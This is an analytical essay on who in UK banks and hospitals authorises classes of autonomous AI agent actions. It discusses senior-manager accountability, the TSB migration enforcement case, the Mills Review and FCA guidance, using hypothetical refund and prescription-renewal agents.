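# Who signs off on classes of autonomous AI actions in banks and hospitals

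## Four approvals behind an automated action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as making payments, writing records or changing code. Banks and hospitals have begun to let agents act without a person approving each action, but someone must still authorise what the agents may do. Rules on personal accountability, model approval, change control and clinical authority determine who that is, but they were written with people or slowly changing software in mind.

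An agent decides more of how to do a task than older software does. A conventional trading algorithm runs a strategy that someone fixed beforehand, and a text generator produces text only when prompted. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as starting from a goal, breaking it into steps, picking tools and changing course as results come in. Vendors use the word more loosely. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned and published in July, Mills (2026) complains that people now apply it to rules-based workflows with little autonomy. Genuine agents, on Mills's account, choose their own methods and tools and decide when to bring in a person. This last ability matters most for sign-off, because if the agent chooses when to ask, people are sure of a say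 only at stopping points that someone else has imposed on it.

### Two cases, and the trouble with volume

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle complaints about fees. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the account history and the fee schedule, and, if the fee looks wrong, refunds it and writes to the customer. It is allowed to refund existing customers up to £250 at a time, and it issues about 40,000 refunds a month.

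The second example, also invented, is a hospital agent that renews repeat prescriptions. For medicines on a fixed list, it checks the patient's record for anything that should stop the renewal, such as an overdue blood test or a new drug that interacts with the old one. If it finds nothing, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy. Both agents pass anything they would otherwise refuse to a member of staff, because refusing is also an action and can leave a customer without money or a patient without tablets.

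Forty thousand refunds a month come to roughly one every 15 seconds of working time. If a reviewer spent just two minutes reading each complaint and account history, the bank would need some 1,300 hours of review a month, or about eight full-time reviewers. The bank could afford them, but they would use up much of the money the agent saves, and their job would consist of approving refunds. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to read, lack the right information or rely too readily on the output.

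Software review is already under the same strain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators, found that software engineering is the industry's most mature use of AI. It also concluded that the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review less effective. That conclusion fits the arithmetic, but it is the researchers' judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

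Longer tasks also make it less practical for a person to approve every action. Mills cites estimates by the evaluator METR that in March 2024 a leading model could finish alone, about half the time, a software task that would take a person around four minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate had risen to 12 hours. An agent takes many small steps on a task of that size, and a person who had to approve each one would save little effort by using the agent.

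So firms have to choose whether a person approves each action beforehand, monitors the workflow as it runs, or reviews the exceptions afterwards. Mills expects them to choose by risk, automating more where a task is routine and easy to reverse. The refund fits that description well. The prescription renewal is also routine, but it can't be reversed once the patient has swallowed the tablet.

### Four questions in one signature

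Ask who signed off on the refund agent and there are at least four answers, possibly naming four different people.

One answer is whoever is accountable for the outcome. If the agent at a UK bank pays out wrongly for three months, the regulator will want to speak to a senior manager, a named individual whom it can hold personally responsible for an area of the firm. Here that is presumably the person who runs customer service, who need not have approved anything. At the hospital, the candidates include the doctor who first prescribed the medicine, the medical director and the hospital as an organisation. Accountability in finance is also less settled than it looks. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and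 vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

Someone else approves the system for a particular use. Banks do this through model risk management, their process for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. Its central step is validation, in which people independent of the developers test a model for its intended use. The approval covers only that use, so an agent approved for fee complaints would need separate approval to deal with customers who cannot repay a loan. At the hospital, the people in charge of clinical safety would have to approve the renewal agent. If the software counts as a medical device, a regulator might have to approve it first.

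Another approval covers changes to the system, such as when a supplier updates the underlying model, an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, or a pharmacist adds a medicine to the list. Someone has to decide which changes are material, meaning that an earlier approval no longer covers the system. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material. In an experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) refreshed a credit model and saw one applicant's score move by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original refusal. The applicant was borderline, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. Still, few change managers would have stopped a routine refresh, and this one altered a decision that the bank might have to defend months later. Han concludes that a firm should renew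 an agent's authority after any material change to its models, to how its parts work together, or to the evidence the firm keeps.

The last approval is authority for the act itself, such as refunding a particular customer or renewing a particular patient's prescription. A bank clerk gets this authority from a job description and a payment limit. The bank can largely decide for itself who may issue a £250 refund, but the law generally reserves prescribing to qualified professionals, so this approval is the hardest one for the hospital. An agent has no such authority of its own, so either a person approves the particular act or someone has approved all acts of that kind beforehand.

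An automated action can have some of the four approvals and lack others. Suppose the bank's validators pass the refund agent in March, and in May the supplier replaces the agent's model. Every refund stays below £250, so the agent still has authority to pay, and the senior manager still answers for the results. But nobody at the bank authorised the change, and the validators approved only the old model. Suppose instead that the hospital's agent, tested and unchanged, renews a medicine that is not on the list. Approval for use and control of changes are both in order, but the agent had no authority to renew that medicine.

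Writers on banking and healthcare have begun to separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, treats capability as only part of the decision and tells banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. For hospitals, Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, expects effective users to give some systems substantial responsibility and wants them to do so deliberately. In Han's example, a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the bank lets the same agent, with the same model, refuse the loan, it must be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal later.

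### What a class-level mandate is

A class of actions is a set of acts defined in advance by type, limits and conditions, such as fee refunds of up to £250 to existing customers. A class-level mandate is a named person's written, revocable authorisation for an agent to perform any act in a class without further approval. It limits each act and normally also sets a cumulative limit, which caps the total number or value of acts in a given period.

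Mills uses nearly the same words, "pre-authorised, bounded and revocable mandates", when discussing agents that act for consumers. The idea also applies fairly well to a firm's own agent, because in both cases someone still decides which kinds of action to allow but no longer decides on each action.

Per-action approval is a person's decision to allow one particular act before it takes effect. The approver sees the details of the case, such as the customer and the fee, whereas whoever signs a mandate consents to thousands of cases they will never read.

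A software permission sets what the agent's account can technically do. The account may be able to post credits of any size to the bank's ledger even though the mandate caps them at £250, and a careful bank will restrict the permission to match. But an engineer can grant a permission without having authority to give away the bank's money, and a permission can remain in place after the reason for it has gone.

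A board uses a risk-appetite statement to record how much risk of a given kind the firm will accept. A bank's board might accept small losses from mistaken refunds, for example, but the statement doesn't authorise any person or agent to make a refund.

A contract with the vendor does not authorize an automated action. The vendor can promise accuracy and agree to pay for failures, which divides the cost of a mistake between the two companies, but it has no authority over the bank's money to pass on. Mills points out that firms remain responsible for the services they provide when they use other companies' models.

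### Five roles for the human

Mills sorts uses of AI by what is left for the person to do, in a scheme adapted from Feng and colleagues' 2025 work on levels of autonomy. The names describe the person's role, so the "consultant" is the person whom the AI consults. The right-hand column below applies each role to the refund work.

| Human role | Division of work in Mills | Fee refunds at that level |
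|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | A clerk asks for a summary of the complaint, then decides and pays |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Clerk and AI go through the account history and build the case |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the human decides | AI proposes a £40 refund; the clerk settles the amount and pays |
| Approver | AI prepares the action, the human authorises it | AI sets up the credit; the clerk approves it |
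| Observer | AI acts within boundaries, the human monitors | AI pays; a supervisor watches totals, samples and complaints |

An approver signs off on each action. Under a class-level mandate, nobody decides on individual actions, so the human role is that of an observer. In Mills's bank examples, engineers are approvers when they approve each release of AI-written code, and observers when AI maintains the code "within mandates" and they monitor the outcome. Mills thinks senior managers will find it hardest to show evidence of meaningful control in the second case. The top step of Han's shorter ladder (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously) also corresponds to the observer role.

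The line between approver and observer is not always clear, because Mills also describes approvers who approve only the higher-risk steps or the exceptions, while the rest go through without approval. It works better to assign the role to a class of actions than to an agent, since the same refund agent can have an observer for a £40 refund and an approver for a £400 one. The term "observer" also understates the job, because someone has to set the agent's limits before anyone can watch it work within them. The person who signed for the refunds may not be the supervisor who watches them.

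### How far banks and hospitals have gone

For banks the best count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several kinds of use:

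- 80% used agents to support decisions
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. The 46% is more interesting here, because an agent under a class-level mandate also acts within predefined rules. But the survey category does not require a mandate, so a firm could tick that box even if its rules were backed only by a software permission.

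Most of this activity also doesn't involve customers' money. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. A firm using the invented refund agent would be ahead of nearly all of them. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

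Other surveys give very different figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still at the pilot stage and 23% further on. Fintech companies led traditional institutions by 57% to 45%. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms, against 2% in the British survey. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from what counts as "autonomy". If every agent that acts within predefined rules is counted, the British figure is at least 46%. The gap supports the advice of Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, to treat adoption claims cautiously because there is no clear definition.

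DIGIT reports a British finding that 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. That gap should worry anyone about to sign a mandate, because the observer's role is to monitor.

Hospital figures are poorer, and none isolates agents that act alone. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI, according to the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, but that covers AI of every kind. A more relevant September survey by Imprivata found that 88% of healthcare organisations were preparing for autonomous agents and 72% had AI in use that nobody had approved, according to Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*. Imprivata sells access-control software to hospitals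 and benefits from alarm about unapproved AI, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Preparing for agents is also very different from letting one renew a prescription. In October, technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere were still naming uses of AI that they would not deploy, in interviews with Bruce (2026) for *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*. But if the 72% is even roughly right, many hospitals have yet to decide who approves an AI system for a use, let alone who authorises its actions.

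## Personal accountability and the test of reasonable steps

British regulators can hold a senior manager to account for the refund agent under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which dates from 2016. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime's detailed requirements went into statute because confidence in financial oversight was low after the financial crisis. The FCA enforces the regime on conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, enforces it on safety and soundness.

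Under the regime, regulators designate certain jobs as senior management functions, among them chief executive, chief risk officer and chief operations officer, and a bank normally needs a regulator's approval before anyone takes one on. A catch-all, the "other overall responsibility" function, covers the most senior person in charge of an area who holds no other such function. With each application, the bank files a Statement of Responsibilities, which records what that person will answer for. Under rules restated in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), any responsibility the bank has not assigned falls to the chief executive by default. The chief executive is therefore responsible for any AI agent that no senior manager has claimed.

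### What a regulator has to prove

Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the FCA three grounds for finding an individual guilty of misconduct, and section 66B sets the conditions for the PRA. A person may have broken a conduct rule, or may have been knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm. The remaining ground, known as the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers. To use it, the FCA has to show that:

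- the firm breached a regulatory requirement, or went on breaching it
- the person was a senior manager of the firm at the time
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing

A bad refund is therefore not enough. If the agent pays £40 to a customer who was owed nothing, the bank has lost the money but has probably breached no requirement. It's different if the agent misreads the fee schedule and settles thousands of complaints for £12 each when the bank owed £30, because regulators have rules on how banks treat complaints. Because the test also covers a breach "continuing", a manager who acted sensibly when the agent went live can still fail it in the third month.

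The regulator has the burden of proving that a manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament had first planned a "presumption of responsibility", which would have required managers to show that they had taken such steps, but dropped it before it took effect. Section 25 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 instead made the absence of reasonable steps one of the things to be shown against the manager. In a later policy statement, the FCA accepted that "it is for the FCA to prove that they did not". This protects managers less if they have no record of what they checked, because the regulator's case is then much easier to prove.

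The conduct rules offer another route, which by its terms doesn't depend on a breach by the firm. Under the PRA's *Senior Manager Conduct Rules*, senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively (Rule 1) and complies with regulatory requirements (Rule 2). Under Rule 3, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that any delegation of their responsibilities is "to an appropriate person", and must oversee how that person carries them out. Rule 4 requires them to disclose what the regulators would reasonably expect to know. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) has the same wording on control, compliance and delegation.

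"Reasonable" has no fixed meaning, but DEPP 6.2, a chapter of the FCA's enforcement manual, lists what the FCA will weigh. *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2016), which the law firm Simmons & Simmons updated when the list became final in 2017, sets out 18 considerations, and the FCA can add others. Several concern whether the manager took care over the information they received, challenged and corroborated it where appropriate, sought independent expert opinion, and maintained an adequate understanding of anything they had delegated. Others concern what the manager did about known problems, how clear the reporting lines were, and how well one postholder handed over to the next. A delegate must have the "capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill" for the job, and the decision to delegate must itself have been reasonable. The FCA has also said that it won't judge with hindsight,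 and that it will look beyond a Statement of Responsibilities to find out who actually ran the activity.

The 18 considerations do not include whether the manager approved individual transactions. The closest is whether the manager inadequately monitored highly profitable or unusual transactions.

The reforms of April 2026 do not change this test and mostly reduce paperwork. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a bank now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time. The senior manager conduct rules now apply to whoever stands in. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) responds to concerns about fairness to stand-ins by noting that the PRA already considers how long someone has been in the role. Banks may also wait up to six months before sending the regulators a changed Statement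 of Responsibilities, and need send only the latest version. The regulators' copy may name the wrong person during that time, so the bank's own record of who authorised an agent, and when, has to be right.

Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury plans to repeal the statutory provisions on Statements of Responsibilities and leave the regulators to decide what to require. It also wants to let banks notify the regulators of some senior appointments without waiting for approval. People appointed that way would still be senior managers, accountable for their areas.

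### The letter that TSB's technology chief relied on

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer platform in 2018. The case did not involve AI, but it is the most useful enforcement case for thinking about agents. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the delegation and the assurance he accepted in enough detail to show what a regulator thinks falls short of reasonable steps.

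TSB had about 5.2 million customers and was leaving a platform owned by Lloyds, its former parent. Abarca was accountable for the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the technology arm of its new Spanish owner, Sabadell. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB. The bank delegated the design, building, testing and running of the new platform to SABIS, which relied on 85 subcontractors that had no contracts with TSB.

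Abarca had reason to be wary. TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that testing had missed defects that caused some incidents, and that recovery had been too slow. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

On 5 April 2018, a little over two weeks before the main move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter with early test results. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would turn up no cause for concern, and cited confirmations from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical. It had requested these only the day before, and all but one of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers never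 included the letter, although the memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long.

The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking did not work properly. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them. The PRA and the FCA together fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. Abarca's penalty was 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled.

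The PRA found that the chief information officer had breached Rule 2 because he accepted a confirmation that was partly a statement of intention as evidence of finished work. He didn't check whether SABIS had looked critically at its subcontractors' promises, and didn't ask for an updated confirmation before the board decided. He also could not rely on the fact that the subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA did not object to the outsourcing itself, or expect him to run the tests personally. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness, but concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

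Suppose the refund agent's supplier writes to the bank that its new model has done well in early tests and that it expects no problems with the rest. The head of customer service forwards a one-line summary and signs. This would nearly repeat what happened with the TSB letter, and even a well-drafted mandate would make no difference.

The comparison has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. TSB's migration was also a single large change that the bank could not, in practice, undo, whereas a bank can switch off a refund agent the day after launch. But a customer who receives £12 instead of £30 may never notice, while TSB's customers noticed within hours that they couldn't reach their money.

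### The argument for a class-level mandate

Supporters of class-level mandates can argue as follows:

1. A senior manager's duty is to control a business, and it does not require them to approve each act within it.
2. Senior managers already let other people act within limits without approving each act, and that can be reasonable.
3. Letting an AI agent act within written limits does not differ from this in any way that matters to the test.
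4. A class-level mandate can therefore be one of a senior manager's reasonable steps.

People who make this argument often reason directly from clerks to agents and leave out the third premise, which nearly all the disagreement is about.

The claim that the duty concerns control is hard to deny. Rule 1 is about a business being "controlled effectively", and the statutory duty is about steps to prevent a breach. *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, by Finn, Stringer and Nakvi of PA Consulting, notes that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. The three consultants advise banks on this kind of governance and have an interest in its being workable, but the text of the rules supports their point. However, the argument only works for acts that are small and alike. A manager may need to be personally involved in a single act so large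 that it takes up the whole business for a day, as TSB's migration did.

Delegation within limits is also familiar. The head of customer service at a large bank has never met most of the clerks who issue refunds, and doesn't approve each £40 refund. Rule 3 presupposes that managers delegate, and the FCA's considerations describe how to do it well. They also attach conditions, and those conditions make it reasonable to leave the clerks alone. The bank hired the clerks for their competence, someone supervises them, and if one does something odd, a colleague may well mention it.

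So the argument needs a substitute for each of those conditions when software takes the clerk's place. Three objections say that there isn't one.

### Software is not "an appropriate person"

Read literally, Rule 3 prohibits managers from delegating responsibilities to AI agents. It allows delegation only to an appropriate person, and software isn't a person, so a manager who hands refunds to an agent would break the rule.

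A counterargument is that the manager has not delegated any responsibility to the agent, because Rule 3 concerns "delegation of your responsibilities" and issuing a refund is a task. Banks have let computers calculate interest for decades, and nobody thought this made the computers responsible for savings. The manager can delegate responsibility for the refund operation to a human deputy, who must be an appropriate person, and the deputy can run it with clerks, an agent or both. Abarca's case fits this reading fairly well, because the PRA brought it under Rule 2, on compliance, even though SABIS was a company doing an enormous amount of delegated work.

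This answers the objection but makes the argument's second premise less useful. If the agent is only a tool, its manager can't also claim the protection, however limited, that the rules give someone who has chosen a competent delegate and relied on them. Reasonable trust in a deputy is at least the start of a defence, but a manager who claims to have reasonably trusted an agent has to explain how it was tested, limited and monitored before the claim means much.

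A tool also lacks the duties of a member of staff. Under guidance the FCA added in April, a manager can breach Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to see that employees and contractors who learn of a reportable problem pass it on. An agent that handles 800 similar complaints about one fee in a week won't flag the pattern unless someone has built an alert for it.

### Overseeing what nobody can predict

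A manager can ask a clerk to explain an odd decision and get a sense of how the clerk will decide next time. Even the developers of an agent that picks its own steps may not know how it will handle an unusual complaint, so it seems strange to say that the head of customer service oversees it.

Managers oversee clerks without predicting each decision, by setting limits, watching totals and samples, and stopping work when necessary. They can oversee an AI agent in the same way. Forty thousand refunds a month would cost the bank £10 million at the £250 maximum, but about £1.6 million if the average refund is nearer £40. A cumulative limit of £2 million would cap the loss without anyone having to predict individual decisions. This works only if the payment system enforces the limit, because the agent might unpredictably fail to follow an instruction to stay below it.

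The reply is much weaker for harm to customers, because a cap on payments does nothing for people who receive too little, so the manager has to rely on checks. If the agent underpays 2% of refunds roughly at random, checking 100 refunds a month has about an 87% chance of catching at least one. If the error affects only people with a discontinued type of account, say 40 refunds a month, the same checks will miss it about nine months out of ten. A human team can make concentrated mistakes too, but an agent is likely to repeat the same mistake whenever the same facts come up, and no second clerk will handle the next case differently and expose it.

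Finn and colleagues sensibly propose that the manager should personally understand the agent's purpose, constraints, main drivers, limitations and risk indicators well enough to challenge its use and to act when it misbehaves. They worry most about reporting that plays down exceptions, leaving a manager accountable on paper but unable to see what is going on. TSB's board was in roughly that position when its only information on SABIS's readiness was one paragraph from Abarca.

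Sometimes a manager won't be able to meet that standard. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that detailed checks on a supplier's proprietary system may not be realistic. Abarca's case suggests that this difficulty doesn't lower the standard. If the bank can't find out how the agent handles a certain kind of complaint, the manager can leave that kind out of the class or decline to sign.

### Liability without practical control

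The last objection is that a regulator that punishes a manager for an act that no human chose is using the manager as a scapegoat, but the regime won't deter anyone if the regulator excuses every manager who followed a process.

Addleshaw Goddard offers a good test case for fairness, in which a senior manager approves a tool that did well in a pilot. The manager has been advised that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the safeguards are imperfect. Waiting times fall from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the outcome they would have had anyway, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present rules.

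That seems right for the decision to approve. The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were unreasonable for someone in that position, and may not use hindsight, so the standard falls short of strict liability. But the example leaves out what happens after approval. At the refund agent's volume, 5% is 2,000 badly handled customers every month. When the first month's figures arrive, the manager has information that nobody had at approval. Leaving the agent running is then a new decision, which the manager fully controls, and the duty not to let a breach continue applies to it. Fairness is a problem only for a manager who signs without any power to narrow the class or stop the agent, and the remedy is to give them that power or find another signatory.

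It is harder to say whether the regime deters carelessness. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but cases about reasonable steps have been rare. Abarca was penalised five years after the migration, and his discounted penalty was about a tenth of a year's income. The PRA's next such case ended in January 2024 with a fine of £118,808 for Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, according to Allen & Overy's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. Macfarlanes also noted that the findings against Abarca concerned his own assurance to the board, which left open whether a senior manager might be liable for failings by subordinates. An AI agent's failings are one step further removed from the senior manager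 than a subordinate's.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, evidence given to a parliamentary inquiry that reported in January 2026 suggests that uncertainty about personal liability may be holding back the use of AI in some areas. A rule that deters careful managers from using agents but seldom reaches careless ones could leave the careless ones running most of the agents. Clearer guidance would probably help more than larger fines, and the regulators' 2026 statements on AI have begun to provide some.

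### Who signs for the refund agent

At least three senior managers at the hypothetical bank could plausibly sign off. The head of customer service oversees the handling of complaints, the chief operations officer usually answers for technology, and the chief risk officer answers for the risk control framework. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that the head of a business area could avoid responsibility by saying it belonged to the other two. Finn and colleagues also leave accountability with the manager whose customers the agent affects, and have a central owner set standards for testing, monitoring and reporting.

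Whoever answers for complaints should therefore sign. That person can define a good outcome, sees the figures that would reveal a bad one, and can send the work back to clerks. The chief operations officer is a poor choice because an agent can work flawlessly in technical terms and still apply the fee schedule unfairly. A chief risk officer who signed would later have to challenge their own decision.

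The other two could also be held accountable. In 2017 the PRA made the chief operations function responsible for a bank's outsourcing obligations, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation Authority Publishes Policy Statement on Strengthening Individual Accountability in Banking* (2017). The chief operations officer would presumably have to obtain from the model's supplier the kind of evidence that Abarca didn't get from SABIS. Hunter had held the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer at various times, and the PRA assessed how he had performed each. A&O Shearman infers that responsibility for failures of systems and controls is unlikely to rest with a single senior manager.

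In a large bank, the head of customer service may sit a level below the senior managers. They can still sign the mandate if they are an appropriate person to hold that responsibility, but the senior manager above them remains accountable for it and has to oversee them. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* suggests that senior managers review whether each area of their business is clearly assigned to a particular individual. An agent's mandate is an obvious place to name that individual.

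On this reading, the UK regime would allow one written authorisation for all refunds up to £250. No rule requires a person to approve each refund, and a signed document showing the limits, the evidence behind them and the power to revoke would be good evidence of control. The document alone would not satisfy the reasonable steps test, because the manager has to keep checking and act on what the checks find. A new manager also can't simply rely on a predecessor's signature. The FCA considers whether a manager took reasonable steps to assess the controls they inherited, so a new head of customer service who finds the agent already issuing 40,000 refunds a month should read the test results and either sign again or stop the agent.

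## What regulators have told senior managers about AI agents

Britain has no rule about AI agents for senior managers to follow, and the FCA does not plan to write one. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told MPs in 2025 that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP. The trade publication FOW (2026) quotes a blog post from last June in which another official made the same point. Managers have to work out what the regime requires of them from reviews, speeches, examples of practice and web pages.

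Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes a consultation in which the regulators considered three options: a new prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing Statements of Responsibilities, or guidance on how the reasonable steps test applies to AI. There is still no prescribed responsibility for AI. Addleshaw Goddard points out that firms therefore decide for themselves who is accountable, though the FCA has made clear that somebody must be. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even where the firm has outsourced the system.

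Guidance isn't binding, but following it can protect a manager. Under its enforcement manual, the FCA will not act against someone for behaviour that it considers to be in line with its guidance, or with other material published in support of its rules, that was current at the time. Specific guidance gives more protection. If the FCA wrote that a bank should try a refund agent on 5,000 past complaints before launch, a manager who had done so could cite that guidance. A manager told to have "appropriate oversight" gets much less protection, because the FCA will decide afterwards what was appropriate.

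### What MPs asked for

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance on consumer protection rules and accountability by the end of the year. On accountability, it particularly wanted the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects senior managers to have when AI could cause harm. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms welcomed the absence of special AI rules but struggled to apply existing rules to untested situations.

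Assurance here means the evidence a manager obtains that a system works, and it was the deciding issue in Carlos Abarca's case. For the refund agent, a useful answer would cover who should run the tests, what share of wrong refunds is tolerable, and how soon to repeat the tests. It might also cover what to do when the supplier won't reveal how its model works.

The parliamentary committee could only make recommendations, but the FCA responded by promising further guidance in the form of examples of good and poor practice. FOW reports that Henrike Mueller, who leads the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, wrote in June that the guidance needed to "answer the most urgent questions".

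### Mills on approvers and observers

Mills received 140 written submissions for the FCA's review, and no firm argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability. Firms wanted to know how to comply with the regime as they automated more.

Mills's answer depends on the human's role. The regime "operates effectively" when the person is an operator, collaborator or consultant, although a consultant may need to challenge the AI's output. It becomes more complex when the person is an approver, because the AI's processes are harder to oversee. It reaches a "pressure point" when the person is an observer. Mills thinks accountability remains clear even then, but is "harder to exercise".

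In that last phrase, Mills is worried about two gaps that could open up, not reporting a finding that the regime breaks down. The regulator might be unable to tell who was responsible in practice for what an AI system did, or the responsible person might be unable to exercise meaningful control over it. A class-level mandate helps a lot with the first gap because it has a name and a date on it. It helps much less with the second because the manager still has to monitor the agent and be able to stop it.

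Mills links the warning to a lack of guidance, the opacity of AI systems and model drift, in which a system's performance changes after approval. The refund agent's performance could drift even if nobody changes the agent. If the bank launches an account with an unusual fee structure in June, an agent approved in March because it handled that month's complaints well may do badly on July's, which come from a different set of customers.

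Opacity and drift affect approvers too. A clerk who approves each refund sees the customer's complaint and the proposed amount, but cannot see how the model reached that amount or whether its accuracy has slipped. Mills's higher rating for the approver role therefore depends on how much the clerk checks, which may not be much at 40,000 refunds a month. The difference between approver and observer is probably smaller than the ratings suggest, at least for small, frequent actions.

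Mills thinks future models may be less opaque, which could ease the pressure on managers. Better tools for checking AI before and after launch could also help them take reasonable steps, including over models that other companies supply. A manager signing off this month can't count on less opaque models, but access to better tools depends partly on what the bank is willing to pay for.

Mills also argues for keeping individuals accountable, because firms racing to adopt AI may start to treat fines as a cost of growth. A bank could budget for a penalty over mishandled complaints as it does for fraud losses, but a manager who might personally face sanctions has a reason to object. The strength of that reason depends on enforcement, which has been rare. Mills cites the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to show that nobody can sue or prosecute the agent instead,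 because AI systems have no legal personality.

### The third recommendation

Mills's third of seven priority recommendations, on accountability, is that the FCA consider monitoring the move towards autonomous AI and adapting its frameworks accordingly. The FCA would track how many firms are shifting people into the approver and observer roles, and clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. It would also look for areas where clarification is no longer enough and the framework itself has to change.

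The most practical part is about evidence. Mills wants firms to be able to show that they:

- monitor how a system behaves
- go on testing it once it is in operation
- have controls that detect when it leaves its expected bounds
- have a governance process that responds to what the monitoring finds

At the hypothetical bank, that might mean counting refunds daily by account type, having a person rework a monthly sample from scratch, setting an alarm on any credit above £250, and naming someone who must act when the alarm sounds. None of these checks requires anyone to look at each refund. The list suits a class of actions quite well, perhaps because Mills wrote it with observers in mind.

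But the list is addressed to the FCA and describes what it should come to expect from firms. Decisions on all seven recommendations rest with the FCA's board and executive. Mills proposed a review of the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates, within three to six months, but gave no timetable for the work on accountability.

Law firms read the Mills Review as favouring continuity. Freshfields (2026) stresses its call for "disciplined and progressive" adaptation, and A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the senior managers regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. That reading is fair for the next year or two. But the review also says that certain frameworks "will require adaptation" once systems move beyond the approver stage. An agent with a class-level mandate is already beyond that stage, so a bank that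 signs such a mandate now should expect to revisit it.

### Good and poor practice

The FCA published the promised *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It collects examples from the regulator's supervision, its talks with industry, and the schemes in which it lets firms try out AI. According to LawFuel, it concentrates on governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) that it also warns of "overreliance" on these providers.

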